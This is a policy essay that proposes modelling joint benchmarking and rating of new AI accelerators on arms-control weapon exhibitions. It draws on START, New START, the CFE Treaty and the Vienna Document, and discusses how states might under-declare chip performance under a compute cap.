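# Exhibitions of new weapon types as a model for joint benchmarking of new AI accelerators

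## What a weapon exhibition is and why chip ratings might need one

In March 2011 Russia showed its new RS-24 missile, and the road vehicle that carries and launches it, to a team of American inspectors. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped both countries' long-range nuclear forces, required this. The inspectors could compare the missile with the measurements Russia had reported, and they learned what an RS-24 looks like before they had to recognise one at a Russian base.

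Arms controllers call such an event an exhibition. The state that shows the weapon is the exhibiting party, and the state that checks it is the inspecting party. Inspectors check the declared data, which are what the exhibiting party has formally told them about the weapon. For a missile, these include technical characteristics such as the length and diameter of a stage. Inspectors also look for distinguishing features, the visible or measurable differences that will let them tell this model from a similar one later. In treaties, a distinct model is a "type", and its recognised sub-models are "variants" or "versions".

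START, the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads and attributed a set number of warheads to each type of missile. The label on a missile type therefore determined how much of the limit each missile used up. A state that passed off a heavily armed type as a lightly armed one would have gained room for more weapons.

### Why a limit on computing power needs a rating for each chip

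An accelerator is a chip designed to run the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does far more of these operations at once than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and Huawei makes a rival line called Ascend. Companies train large AI models on thousands of these chips for months, so the number and speed of a country's accelerators roughly limit how much training it can do.

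Counting chips would be a poor way to limit computing power, because one new accelerator can do the work of several old ones. A company's chips may also come from different makers. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, describes Chinese developers who train models on a combination of Nvidia and domestic hardware. He says two of them, Zhipu and DeepSeek, have been working with Huawei on systems that use Ascend processors. An inspector totaling such a company's computing power would need an exchange rate between Nvidia and Huawei chips.

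A rating is the agreed number that sets how much one accelerator of a given type counts under an agreement, much as START set the number of warheads counted for each type of missile. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips of an older type with a rating of 1 and 100,000 of a newer type with a rating of 2. Its total is 300,000 units. If the newer type's rating should be 3, the correct total is 400,000, and the country has a third more computing power than is counted under the agreement. Inspectors could visit every data centre and check every serial number without finding the error, because the country has hidden no chips or buildings.

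That makes a false rating an attractive way to cheat. Hiding 100,000 accelerators means also hiding their halls, power lines and staff, whereas one wrong number in a table can conceal as much computing power and applies to every chip of that type the country ever builds.

### Why the maker's own number would not settle it

A chip's maker has the design, the simulations and its own test results, and it usually writes much of the software that determines how close users get to the chip's top speed. The rival government has only what the maker chooses to publish and what it can learn from any samples it obtains. Under a cap, each side can own more chips if its own chips have low ratings, so it has a reason to under-declare them, meaning to present them as weaker than they are.

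Even when a government honestly reports a low rating, its rival will suspect the number, because the rival knows about the incentive to underrate chips. Each side also gains if the other's chips have high ratings, so neither can simply trust the other's corrections. A test that both sides watch would help an honest government at least as much as it would hurt one that cheats.

A fair objection is that chip companies want to advertise high speeds, so Nvidia could hardly declare a much lower speed to a foreign government than it advertises to customers. Anyone who buys the chip can also measure it. For older chips, this largely answers the worry. China can buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, and Chinese engineers who have one can test it themselves. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called the H200 the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that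 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The objection is weaker for newer chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump has suggested China might get to buy Blackwell, a newer Nvidia line than the H200, after two or three years, when better chips have overtaken it. An agreement would need a rating at the start of a chip's life, when the rival has the least lawful access to it. A state could also order a chip for its own use that no company ever advertises.

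Outsiders do not agree even roughly on how capable Huawei's hardware is. Bessent told CNBC that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them. Triolo more cautiously called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether domestic Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. The two remarks do not flatly contradict each other, since Bessent was defending American chip policy and Triolo was talking about whole systems over months of work, but neither includes a number that a treaty negotiator could use.

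One option is a joint test session, in which both states would test a new accelerator together and record its rating and the features inspectors could later use to identify it. This is a hypothetical design based on arms-control precedents.

The precedents also fit chip ratings imperfectly. Inspectors at a missile exhibition can check many features, such as the length of a stage, by looking and measuring. A chip's dimensions reveal very little about its speed, so somebody has to run it, and the result depends on who wrote the software and who chose the power setting. Exhibitions offer a model for who attends, what they may see and what they sign at the end, but not for how to measure the chip.

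### Where the two governments stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no published agreement between the United States and China limits computing power or assigns a rating to any chip. The two governments have had a dialogue on AI for a few months.

The US-China dialogue on AI began inside the two countries' trade talks. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held a first dialogue during economic consultations in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site udn. At the end of President Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the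 dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The quoted passages describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits but don't mention chips or computing power.

Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two sides to trade best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the known agenda comes to a joint test session, but it concerns AI models, not chips, and each side would still do its own testing at home.

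Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Observers had been watching for discussion of AI chips, but CNA notes that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned them, and that the White House had not yet released its account. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that understanding. An unwritten understanding about a principle is a weak basis for any arrangement that needs inspectors, schedules and agreed numbers.

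On the Monday before the summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese firms' use of advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. VOA reports that the rule covers certain overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, and that some operators already doing so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The US wrote the rule alone, and China had no say in how it measures chips.

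The outlook for a more cooperative approach is mixed. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, then told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. udn reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place or, if it did, what the two teams discussed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

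### How published proposals would count chips

Outside government, people have drafted rules that would need chip ratings. The most explicit about counting is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This model treaty aims to stop anyone from building an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, and it would place most of the world's AI chips under an international agency. The draft describes its thresholds as best guesses.

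The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives 15,840, the H100's total processing performance (TPP), a measure that American export rules also use. For a group of linked chips, an inspector would add up the TPP of each. Any group above 16 H100-equivalents, which is 253,440 TPP or about $500,000 worth of H100s at 2025 prices, would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. The draft's examples of groups above this limit include an Nvidia server, the GB200 NVL72, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, so the unit is meant to apply to chips from different makers.

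With a threshold this low, a chip's rating matters a good deal. If a new accelerator is equivalent to two H100s but its maker declares it at one and a half, a cluster of ten would count as 15 H100s and escape monitoring, though its true capacity is 20.

The draft would also require each state to file a register of its monitored chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and connections to one another, but not their ratings. An inspector would have to find each type's TPP elsewhere and multiply it by the quantity. The articles on definitions, gathering chips into declared sites, watching chip factories and checking how chips are used include no step for confirming a new type's TPP.

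Two things in the draft make this less of an oversight than it may seem. First, it treats the design of faster or more efficient AI chips as restricted research, which the agency would either ban or supervise, so new types ought to be rare. Existing types, including Huawei's, would still need ratings in the first 120 days, though. Second, it leaves a great deal to annexes and lets the agency's technical staff propose changes to definitions and inspection methods, so a procedure for ratings could be added there. The agency would even monitor the stage of production at which makers test finished chips. The purpose is to keep track of the chips, but an inspector who is present when a maker measures a chip's speed would have little more to do to check its rating.

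*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, examines how a state could check what a rival's chips are doing, at the scale of thousands of chips over several months. One of its six methods resembles an audit. Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, give an estimate of all the computing a data centre has done. Inspectors then rerun samples of the declared work on physically secured chips to check that the declarations are true, and compare the total declared work with the estimate to see whether any computing is unexplained.

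This audit depends on knowing how fast the chips are. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to estimate, from a workload and a cluster's specifications, how much of the hardware's top speed the job can use and how much power it should draw. If the chip maker has under-declared the chips' speed, the expected total of work will be too small. Suppose a data centre can do 100 units of work a day, but its chips' declared speed implies 75. The operator can declare 75 units of legitimate work, which matches the expected total, and use the other 25 units a day for something else. The meters would show busy machines, as expected.

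Inspectors might detect this using the secured chips. If these are of the same type as the chips in the data centre, inspectors who rerun a job on them can also time it, and a chip that finishes well ahead of its declared speed would show that the maker understated it. This works only if the secured chips run as fast as the ones outside, and a maker hiding a chip's speed would try to prevent that. Baker and colleagues propose these small clusters for checking declared work and list building them among the tasks still to do. The same equipment could be used to rate a new chip by timing it on an agreed set of jobs.

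## How the CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document handled new types

START, like New START after it, covered long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and each side had to exhibit its new types to the other. Two other agreements, both concluded in November 1990, dealt with tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons in Europe. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), a state that introduced a new tank sent the other members a notice, a few figures and some photographs, but did not have to show them the tank. The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments that more countries had joined, provided for demonstrations of new weapons similar to the START exhibitions.

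### Notice, figures and photographs under the CFE Treaty

The members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It capped five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), which was meant to update the treaty, gives the ceiling for tanks as 40,000. A T-55 from the 1950s and a new Leopard 2 each counted as one tank, so inspectors only had to identify a vehicle as a tank and never needed to know how good it was.

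The treaty lists known weapons in its *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990). Every version of a listed type belongs to that type, so an army could not exclude a T-72 from the count by modifying and renaming it.

When a new type, or a new version of a type already on the lists, entered service with a state's forces in the treaty area, the state had to notify all the other members and send them the technical data and photographs at the same time. Within 60 days, the Joint Consultative Group, a committee of all the member states that handled questions about the treaty, had to start updating the lists. The protocol sets no date for finishing the update.

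Slow updates to the list did little harm, because the treaty's ceilings applied to every weapon that met its definitions, whether or not the group had listed it. Delays would matter more in an agreement on chips, because a new tank counts as one tank immediately, but it isn't obvious how much a new chip should count until the two sides agree on its rating. Negotiators would need a provisional rating to use until then.

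The duty to notify began only when a weapon entered service, so a state could develop and test a new type for years without telling the other parties. It also applied only within the treaty area, so an army could keep a new tank east of the Urals without sending a notice or a photograph.

For a tank, the state had to give the name of the type, its national designation, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. Calibre and weight help determine whether a vehicle counts as a battle tank, which the treaty defines as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres. For a howitzer, the only measurement was the calibre. For a combat aircraft, the state gave only the type and the national designation, not the speed, range or bomb load.

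The photographs were more useful to an inspector than these figures. For each type, one model, called the exemplar, represented the type in the pictures. States did not have to photograph other models that looked much the same from outside, but they had to list on the exemplar's pictures every model they represented.

The protocol required each set of photographs to show one side, the front and the top of the vehicle. The prints had to be black and white, 13 by 18 centimetres, with the vehicle filling at least 80 percent of the picture's width or height. For the side and front views, the camera had to be level with the vehicle and in line with its long axis or at right angles to it, which kept the proportions accurate. A measuring bar with alternating black and white half-metre sections had to stand on, against or close to the vehicle.

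The bar let an inspector work out dimensions that no state had to declare. If a seven-metre vehicle seen from the side filled 80 percent of the print's width, each half-metre section of the bar would be about one centimetre long. An inspector measuring to the nearest millimetre could then estimate the vehicle's length to within about five centimetres, provided the bar stood level with the vehicle's side.

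Each state was responsible only for the accuracy of the data on its own equipment. Nobody checked the data before they went into the lists, so inspectors would have to find any errors later, at a base.

### Where inspectors could look inside

The treaty's inspection rules made no special provision for new types. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, an American commentary, describes four kinds of inspection. Inspectors could visit declared bases, and they could ask to search other areas, though the host could refuse. They could watch states destroy or convert surplus weapons. They could also check helicopters and training aircraft that their owners had reclassified so that they would no longer count. The 1999 adaptation kept the protocol on types and left the Joint Consultative Group to update its lists. Its revised article on inspections does not include examining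 new types among the purposes of inspection, which are to check numbers against the limits and to monitor reductions and reclassifications.

Inspectors did get a closer look when a state claimed that a machine should not count. The most common case was probably the armoured personnel carrier, which takes a squad of infantry into battle. Armies use the same hulls for other jobs, such as carrying mortars or housing a command post. The treaty calls these vehicles look-alikes and does not limit their number. Its lists name well over a hundred, many of which differ from the troop-carrying version mainly on the inside.

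For a look-alike, the photographs had to include a view of the interior that showed what made it different. Under the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors also had the right to confirm at the base that a declared look-alike could not carry an infantry squad. They could have its doors or hatches opened and look in from outside, but the rule gave them no right to climb in. The host could shroud sensitive equipment, such as radios, before they looked. The arrangement works because inspectors only need to see whether there is room for a squad, and covers over the radios do not hide that.

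The MT-LB, a lightly armoured Soviet vehicle, was a harder case because it could carry either troops or ammunition. A footnote in the protocol on types allowed its owners to convert it into a personnel carrier look-alike within 40 months of the treaty's entry into force. They had to remove the squad's seats on the left side and weld ammunition racks to the side and floor at six points or more. An MT-LB without these changes still counted as a personnel carrier. Welded racks were harder to remove than bolted ones, so a vehicle that passed inspection was less likely to be carrying troops soon afterwards.

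Training aircraft went through a similar process. The 1999 text listed seven models of two-seat trainer, including the MiG-21U, none of them new. A state could stop counting one of these aircraft if it removed any components that made it usable in combat and notified the other members, who could then send inspectors. If no state raised a doubt within 30 days of the notice that the work was complete, the aircraft left the count, even without an inspection. If a state did raise a doubt, the aircraft stayed in the count until the members had resolved the doubt.

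These procedures are closer to the problem of chip ratings than the rules for new types are. An owner that wanted a machine to count for less had to let its rivals examine the feature that justified the claim. A state that declares a low rating for a chip is making the same sort of claim. However, rivals cannot see a chip's speed the way they could see missing seats through an open door. Any limit on the speed would also need to be as hard to undo as the welds, which a software setting would not be.

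### Demonstrations under the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is an agreement among the more than fifty member states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States, Russia and the countries of Central Asia. Members agreed to exchange military information and host visits, but the document does not limit how many weapons they can have. It is politically binding, meaning that governments have promised to follow it, but it is not a treaty.

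The rule on new weapons is in the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999). The first state to deploy a new type of major weapon with its forces in Europe or the former Soviet states of Central Asia must arrange a demonstration for all the other members as soon as it can, and no later than one year after deployment begins. A weapon that the US Army keeps at home does not trigger the rule.

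A footnote removes the duty if another member has already demonstrated the same type, so one demonstration covers every army that buys the weapon. Similarly, a later owner may meet the rule on data by confirming that the figures already on file are valid for its own version. Two states that use the same Nvidia chip could save a good deal of work in the same way, though each would want to know that the other's chips match the one both had tested.

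The OSCE's *Decision No. 11/10 Vienna Document Plus* (2010) kept the one-year limit but allowed states, in exceptional cases, to hold a demonstration before formal deployment so that they could combine it with another event. When the change became part of the 2011 edition of the Vienna Document, the OSCE explained that it was meant to save money.

The 1999 text also requires the host to send invitations at least 42 days ahead, stating the place, the duration, the languages and the number of visitors each country may send. Countries must reply at least 21 days ahead with names and passport details, and the host assumes that a country that has not replied is not coming. Visitors pay for their travel to an assembly point, and the host pays for transport, food and lodging from there.

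The host also sets the programme, and visitors must follow its instructions. They may bring special equipment only with the host's permission. The paragraphs on demonstrations and the annex on procedure give visitors no right to measure anything, whereas START inspectors could check a missile's declared dimensions.

Visitors arrived with more information than the CFE Treaty would have given them. Under the Vienna Document, members exchange their plans each December for deploying major weapons the following year. They must provide data on a new type, and photographs of it, with those plans or, at the latest, when they first deploy it. The document requires the same basic figures as the CFE protocol, and adds others for new types.

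| Weapon | Figures under the CFE protocol | Extra figures for new types under the Vienna Document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battle tank | Gun calibre, unladen weight | Night vision, additional armour, track width, ability to float, snorkelling equipment |
| Armoured personnel carrier | Type and calibre of any weapons | Night vision, number of seats, ability to float, snorkelling equipment |
| Gun or howitzer | Calibre | None |
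| Multiple rocket launcher | Calibre | Number of tubes |
| Combat aircraft | None | Type of any built-in weapons |
| Attack helicopter | None | Main role, type of any built-in weapons |

Most of the extra entries for vehicles are yes-or-no answers, such as whether a tank has night vision. The list doesn't include the range of a gun or rocket, the thickness of armour or the accuracy of a weapon, which an opposing army would most want to know.

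Two demonstrations in 2018 show how the rule worked in practice. From 4 to 6 July, Belarus hosted 38 representatives of 19 countries and the OSCE, according to BelTA's *OSCE briefed on Belarusian army's latest weapons* (2018). After a briefing, the visitors were due to see the Polonez rocket launcher and the Nona-M1 120-millimetre mortar at an army brigade's base. Major-General Oleg Voinov, who supervised the event, hoped it would "melt the ice of mistrust". The Belarusian army had received the Polonez in 2016, at least 18 months earlier, so the demonstration appears to have missed the one-year limit, unless Belarus counted deployment from a date after delivery.

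The US Army held its own event on 19 September at Grafenwoehr, a training area in Germany. *US showcases its new weaponry for 28 countries, including Russia* (Egnash, 2018) describes a parked HIMARS rocket launcher and a live-fire display by the Stryker Dragoon, an armoured vehicle. The Army had recently sent both weapons to its units in Europe. It combined the demonstration with a tour of the training area, since the Vienna Document also calls for a visit to a military facility every five years. A Russian colonel, Aleksey Belov, said his delegation was glad to have been invited.

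### What the two methods cost and what they could catch

Sending photographs cost almost nothing, and every member received the same set, which mattered to the poorer states. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, counts 2,351 inspections under the CFE Treaty up to the end of the last reduction phase in November 1995. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova carried out none of them. Wallner explains that the smaller former Soviet states in particular lacked the money and staff to use their rights. They could still look up a new tank's data, and NATO offered the eastern members access to a data bank of all the information states had exchanged.

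The photographs were cheap, but they could expose a false declaration only if someone later went to a base and compared them with the real vehicle. The 2,351 inspections that made this possible were expensive. Wallner reports that, apart from isolated cases, they found no serious treaty violations and that most of the declared information proved correct. A chip agreement that relied on data sheets and photographs would need a similar programme of visits.

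The host of a demonstration had to set aside several days and provide a crew, perhaps ammunition, and transport and lodging for dozens of guests. The guests saw the real weapon, and at Grafenwoehr they could watch it fire. An experienced officer can learn things from this that a photograph does not show, such as how quickly a crew works or how steady a vehicle is when it shoots. But the host chose the crew, the target and the distance. Officers who saw the Polonez at a brigade's base could count its tubes but could not check how far its rockets flew.

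The CFE method was good at catching a state that put a weapon in the wrong category. An inspector who found troop seats in a declared look-alike knew at once that the declaration was false. Giving a false calibre for a gun would also be risky, since the gun is on the outside of the vehicle and appears in the photographs. Neither method would have revealed a tank with a much better aiming system than other states suspected. That tank still counted as one tank under the CFE Treaty, so this was not a failure of verification. Wallner thought it was a weakness of the treaty itself, and doubted that the treaty could control an arms race in quality.

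An agreement on chips would limit their performance. A scaled photograph of an accelerator and its markings could help an inspector recognise it in a server, much as the CFE pictures helped with tanks. A demonstration in the Vienna style would add little. If Huawei engineers ran a program of their own choice on a new Ascend chip while American visitors watched, the visitors would learn that the chip could run at least that fast, but they would not learn its top speed. The Vienna Document's deadline would also be too late for chips, since a state could install a great many in a year.

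The Vienna Document's administrative rules are easier to reuse. They settle the notice period, languages, costs and names of visitors in advance, and they let the host combine events to save money. A single demonstration for all members works less well when the item has to be measured, because only people with access to the instruments can vouch for the result.

### What became of the two agreements

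The 1999 adaptation of the CFE Treaty never came into force. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, after which the NATO members suspended it too.

The Vienna Document held up better than the CFE Treaty. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, Western governments gave it a low priority in the 2000s, and Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty made talks on updating it harder. Russia then initiated the changes that led to the 2011 edition. The OSCE adopted four further decisions in 2012 and 2013, but full updates stopped after Russia's conflict with Ukraine began in 2014. Members kept using the existing rules, and by October 2014, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits to Ukraine.

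The demonstrations also continued. Russian officers went to one at Grafenwoehr in 2018, eleven years after Russia stopped taking part in the CFE Treaty's exchanges and four years after its conflict with Ukraine began. In February 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine's borders, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation from Russia, which began its full-scale invasion later that month.

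## Exhibitions that were held and what they left unsettled

START inspectors came to take measurements, unlike the visitors at a Vienna Document demonstration, and they began work before the treaty was in force. On 17 September 1991, less than seven weeks after the two governments signed it, Soviet inspectors were at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas to examine American bombers.

### The bomber exhibitions of September 1991

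The two foreign ministers signed a side agreement in Moscow on 31 July, the same day as the treaty. It gave each country 240 days, until 27 March 1992, to hold its first exhibitions. The exhibiting party chose the place and diplomats settled the dates, according to the text in the State Department's *Related Agreements*. The inspecting party sent up to 25 names at least 30 days ahead, and the exhibiting party could object to any of them until 10 days before the exhibition.

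The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, an official American commentary, explains that the exhibitions were held in a hurry because regular inspections were due to begin 45 days after the treaty entered into force, and inspectors could not count weapons by type until they could tell the types apart. The early inspection teams could have 15 members instead of the usual ten, because they might have to examine many different weapons.

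The side agreement also kept the inspection reports valid after it ended. This proved useful because the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 and START did not enter into force until 5 December 1994, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. Without the side agreement, the exhibitions could have been delayed by more than three years.

Both sides mainly had to show how to recognise a bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, because START counted such a bomber as several warheads and any other nuclear bomber as one. The Americans held their exhibition from 17 to 19 September, and the Soviet side displayed nine aircraft on 26 and 27 September at Uzin, an air base in Ukraine. The American commentary on START's inspection rules, published online by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the aircraft shown at both exhibitions.

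| Role | American aircraft | Soviet aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles | B-1 (test aircraft), B-52G, B-52H | Blackjack, Bear H for six missiles, Bear H for 16 missiles |
| Equipped for other nuclear weapons | B-1, B-52G | Bear B, Bear G |
| Training | None | Bear A, Bear B |
| Former heavy bomber | None | Bison |
| Naval aircraft outside the main limits | None | Bear D |

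The B-2 stealth bomber was missing because the United States had never tested a long-range nuclear cruise missile from it.

The two B-1s were the same model of bomber, yet one counted for more than the other, much like two chips that share a design but have different ratings. The exhibiting party had to point out the differences with photographs and drawings, and the inspectors could then measure them on the aircraft. A photograph would be much less useful for two chips cut from the same silicon and sold at different speeds, because the chips may look identical.

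Soviet officials used the joints that attach cruise missiles to a bomber as a distinguishing feature. At the last negotiating session, the American delegation declared that these joints were not a proper way to identify American bombers. The Soviet delegation regarded the joints as optional, and the two governments signed the treaty without settling the point.

The Soviet Union had agreed to exhibit the Bear D even though it did not count towards the main limits. Under terms published by the Federation of American Scientists, apparently for the same aircraft, the Soviet Union would exhibit one of 37 planes and show the others if the United States asked. A chip agreement could use a similar rule for a graphics card that its maker says is too weak or too specialised to count as an accelerator.

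Carswell was the first of four American exhibitions, and the Soviet Union was to hold nine, according to a history of the On-Site Inspection Agency on the Federation of American Scientists website. Both countries completed their exhibitions on schedule in the autumn and winter of 1991–92, while the Soviet Union was collapsing. The agency was the Pentagon office that ran American inspections, and its director, General Parker, served as an inspector, as did his Soviet counterpart, General Medvedev.

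Those 13 exhibitions were only the first round, and neither government appears to have published a total for all of START or for New START. Secrecy is part of the reason. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1995), Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency told reporters that they could not watch inspectors at work, because the treaty treated what the inspectors learned as privileged data between governments. He described his inspectors as observers who documented what they saw. The government could take any question raised by their reports to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the treaty's members dealt with disputes.

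The Americans also held a practice exhibition at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, where 17 of them played Russian inspectors, according to an Air Force news item archived by the Federation of American Scientists (1998). They were preparing for START II, a follow-on treaty that never entered into force.

### The first stages of the submarine missiles

A long-range missile has several stages, each with its own engine, which drop away in turn during flight. Under START, a change in the length of the first stage could be grounds for declaring a missile a new type. For most land-based missiles, the exhibiting party displayed a complete missile and a separate first stage, and inspectors measured both.

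Soviet negotiators said their submarine missiles left the factory assembled and could not be taken apart afterwards. The State Department's *Procedures for Confirming the Dimensions of ICBMs and SLBMs*, a treaty annex, therefore let the Soviet Union exhibit these missiles whole, so inspectors had to measure the first stage in place. The commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists points out that inspectors might not be able to tell where the first stage ended and the second began.

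The annex let the United States reopen the question after the exhibitions by asking for a second look and stating what it wanted to confirm. The Soviet Union would then exhibit the missile when it first destroyed one of that type. During the negotiations, American officials had made clear that the only logical way to remove any doubt would be to separate the stage and measure it.

The two sides made other exceptions. The Soviet Union said that it could not safely exhibit a complete, fuelled SS-25, a mobile land-based missile, outside the factory. The Americans accepted this in exchange for the same exemption for their Trident II submarine missile. The third stage of the Soviet SS-N-20 sat under a cap that was very hard to remove, so the inspectors agreed to measure that stage later too. In each case, the owner described a practical difficulty that the other side could do little to check.

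On 14 April 1993, American and Russian negotiators in Geneva agreed on how to carry out the second look. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Agreement Number 7* added Annex 13 to the treaty's inspection rules and named four missile types, the SS-N-8, SS-N-18, SS-N-20 and SS-N-23. Russia would exhibit each type during its first elimination, after giving at least 30 days' notice.

The State Department's *Procedures for Additional Confirmation of the Dimensions of First Stages of SLBMs* (the text of Annex 13) let Russia either show a complete missile next to a separate first stage of the same type, or show a complete missile and then separate its first stage. Russia could separate the stage out of the inspectors' sight, using the explosive device that splits the missile in flight.

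This created a risk that Russia would swap the stage for another one. The inspectors first viewed and measured the complete missile to confirm its type. They could then check that the room used for the separation held no other first stage of that type, and watch every exit until the work was done. They measured the stage after that. Russian escorts took the photographs the inspectors requested, and if a dispute arose, the inspectors could ask them to use the inspectors' camera.

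Annex 13 specifies how to measure the stages but records no results, so the measurements, if Russia held all four exhibitions, are not public. The agreement could not take effect before START did, in December 1994, so the United States had no binding right to these measurements until more than three years after the first exhibitions.

A delay like that did little harm with missiles that stayed in service for decades, but a new accelerator could go out of production in three years. The precautions against a swap would be easier to reuse, because a chip maker may also want to prepare a sample out of its rivals' sight.

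### Was Russia obliged to show Avangard?

From 24 to 26 November 2019, Russia showed American inspectors Avangard, a glider that rides into space on a missile and then manoeuvres towards its target at very high speed. The Russian defence ministry said it arranged the visit "for the purpose of keeping the New START Treaty viable and effective" (Dahlgren, 2019, *Russia Shows Avangard Hypersonic Weapon to United States*). It planned to put Avangard on combat alert the following month.

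The wording sounds like an offer, and arguably it was one. Russia mounted the glider on the SS-19, a missile the Soviet Union had deployed decades earlier and both sides already counted. New START limited missiles and the number of warheads on them, but it had no rules about a warhead's shape. On this view, Russia had put a new warhead on an existing missile and was not obliged to exhibit it.

The treaty requires each side to exhibit every new type, variant or version. Russia appears to have declared the SS-19 with Avangard, or at least its silo, as a new variant. If so, the exhibition was compulsory, although the ministry presented it as a favour. This seems more likely than a voluntary exhibition, but the declaration is not public.

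It was simpler to determine whether Avangard counted under New START. Melamed and Rusten (2019) concluded in *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems*, published shortly before the exhibition, that the treaty did not address gliders as such but that any glider on a long-range missile would count towards the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. They also cited an outside expert's estimate that Russia could deploy Avangard as early as 2022, but Russia was planning to do so within weeks.

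The inspectors may not have been able to tell how many warheads they were looking at. New START allowed the host to cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. Russia probably covered the glider, and a single large cover could in principle hide several ordinary warheads. Under the original START this would not have mattered, because every SS-19 counted as six warheads whatever it carried. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, and counting them under covers worked well for small, cone-shaped warheads but was less convincing for a large glider.

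Chip makers often reuse an existing processor in a new product, for example with faster memory. An agreement would have to state in advance which changes create a new variant that requires another test session. Otherwise the maker would decide, and could do so in its own favor.

### The dispute over converted American weapons

Russia's complaint about American conversions concerned launchers and bombers that no longer counted under New START. The treaty counted a launcher or bomber until its owner eliminated it or converted it so that it could no longer be used in its nuclear role. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes the treaty's rules for elimination and conversion as far less demanding than START's. Both countries completed their reductions by the deadline of 5 February 2018.

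Russia's foreign ministry then said that it could not confirm the conversion of 56 Trident II launch tubes on submarines and 41 B-52H bombers. Russian officials argued that the United States could reverse the changes. The 97 launchers and bombers equaled about an eighth of the 800 that the treaty allowed each side, so the complaint was substantive. The United States replied that the conversions followed the treaty's procedures and that it was in compliance. Melamed and Rusten wrote in 2019 that Russia wanted to extend the treaty despite its concerns about American implementation.

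Both positions can be right, because a state can follow every step of an agreed procedure and still leave its rival unable to confirm that the result is permanent. A software limit on a chip's speed would raise the same doubt, because the rival's engineers could measure the lower speed without learning how long it would last. The negotiators would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a permanent reduction and how to test for it.

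### Were New START's checks too thin?

The dispute over New START's checks began before the treaty took effect. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), written by a group of critics, appeared while the US Senate was deciding whether to approve the treaty. It objected that New START cut inspections from 28 a year to 18 and gave the host 24 hours to prepare a site instead of nine. The United States had also lost its permanent monitors at the Russian factory that built mobile missiles. START had required each side to share the data its missiles transmitted on every test flight, while New START required this for at most five flights a year.

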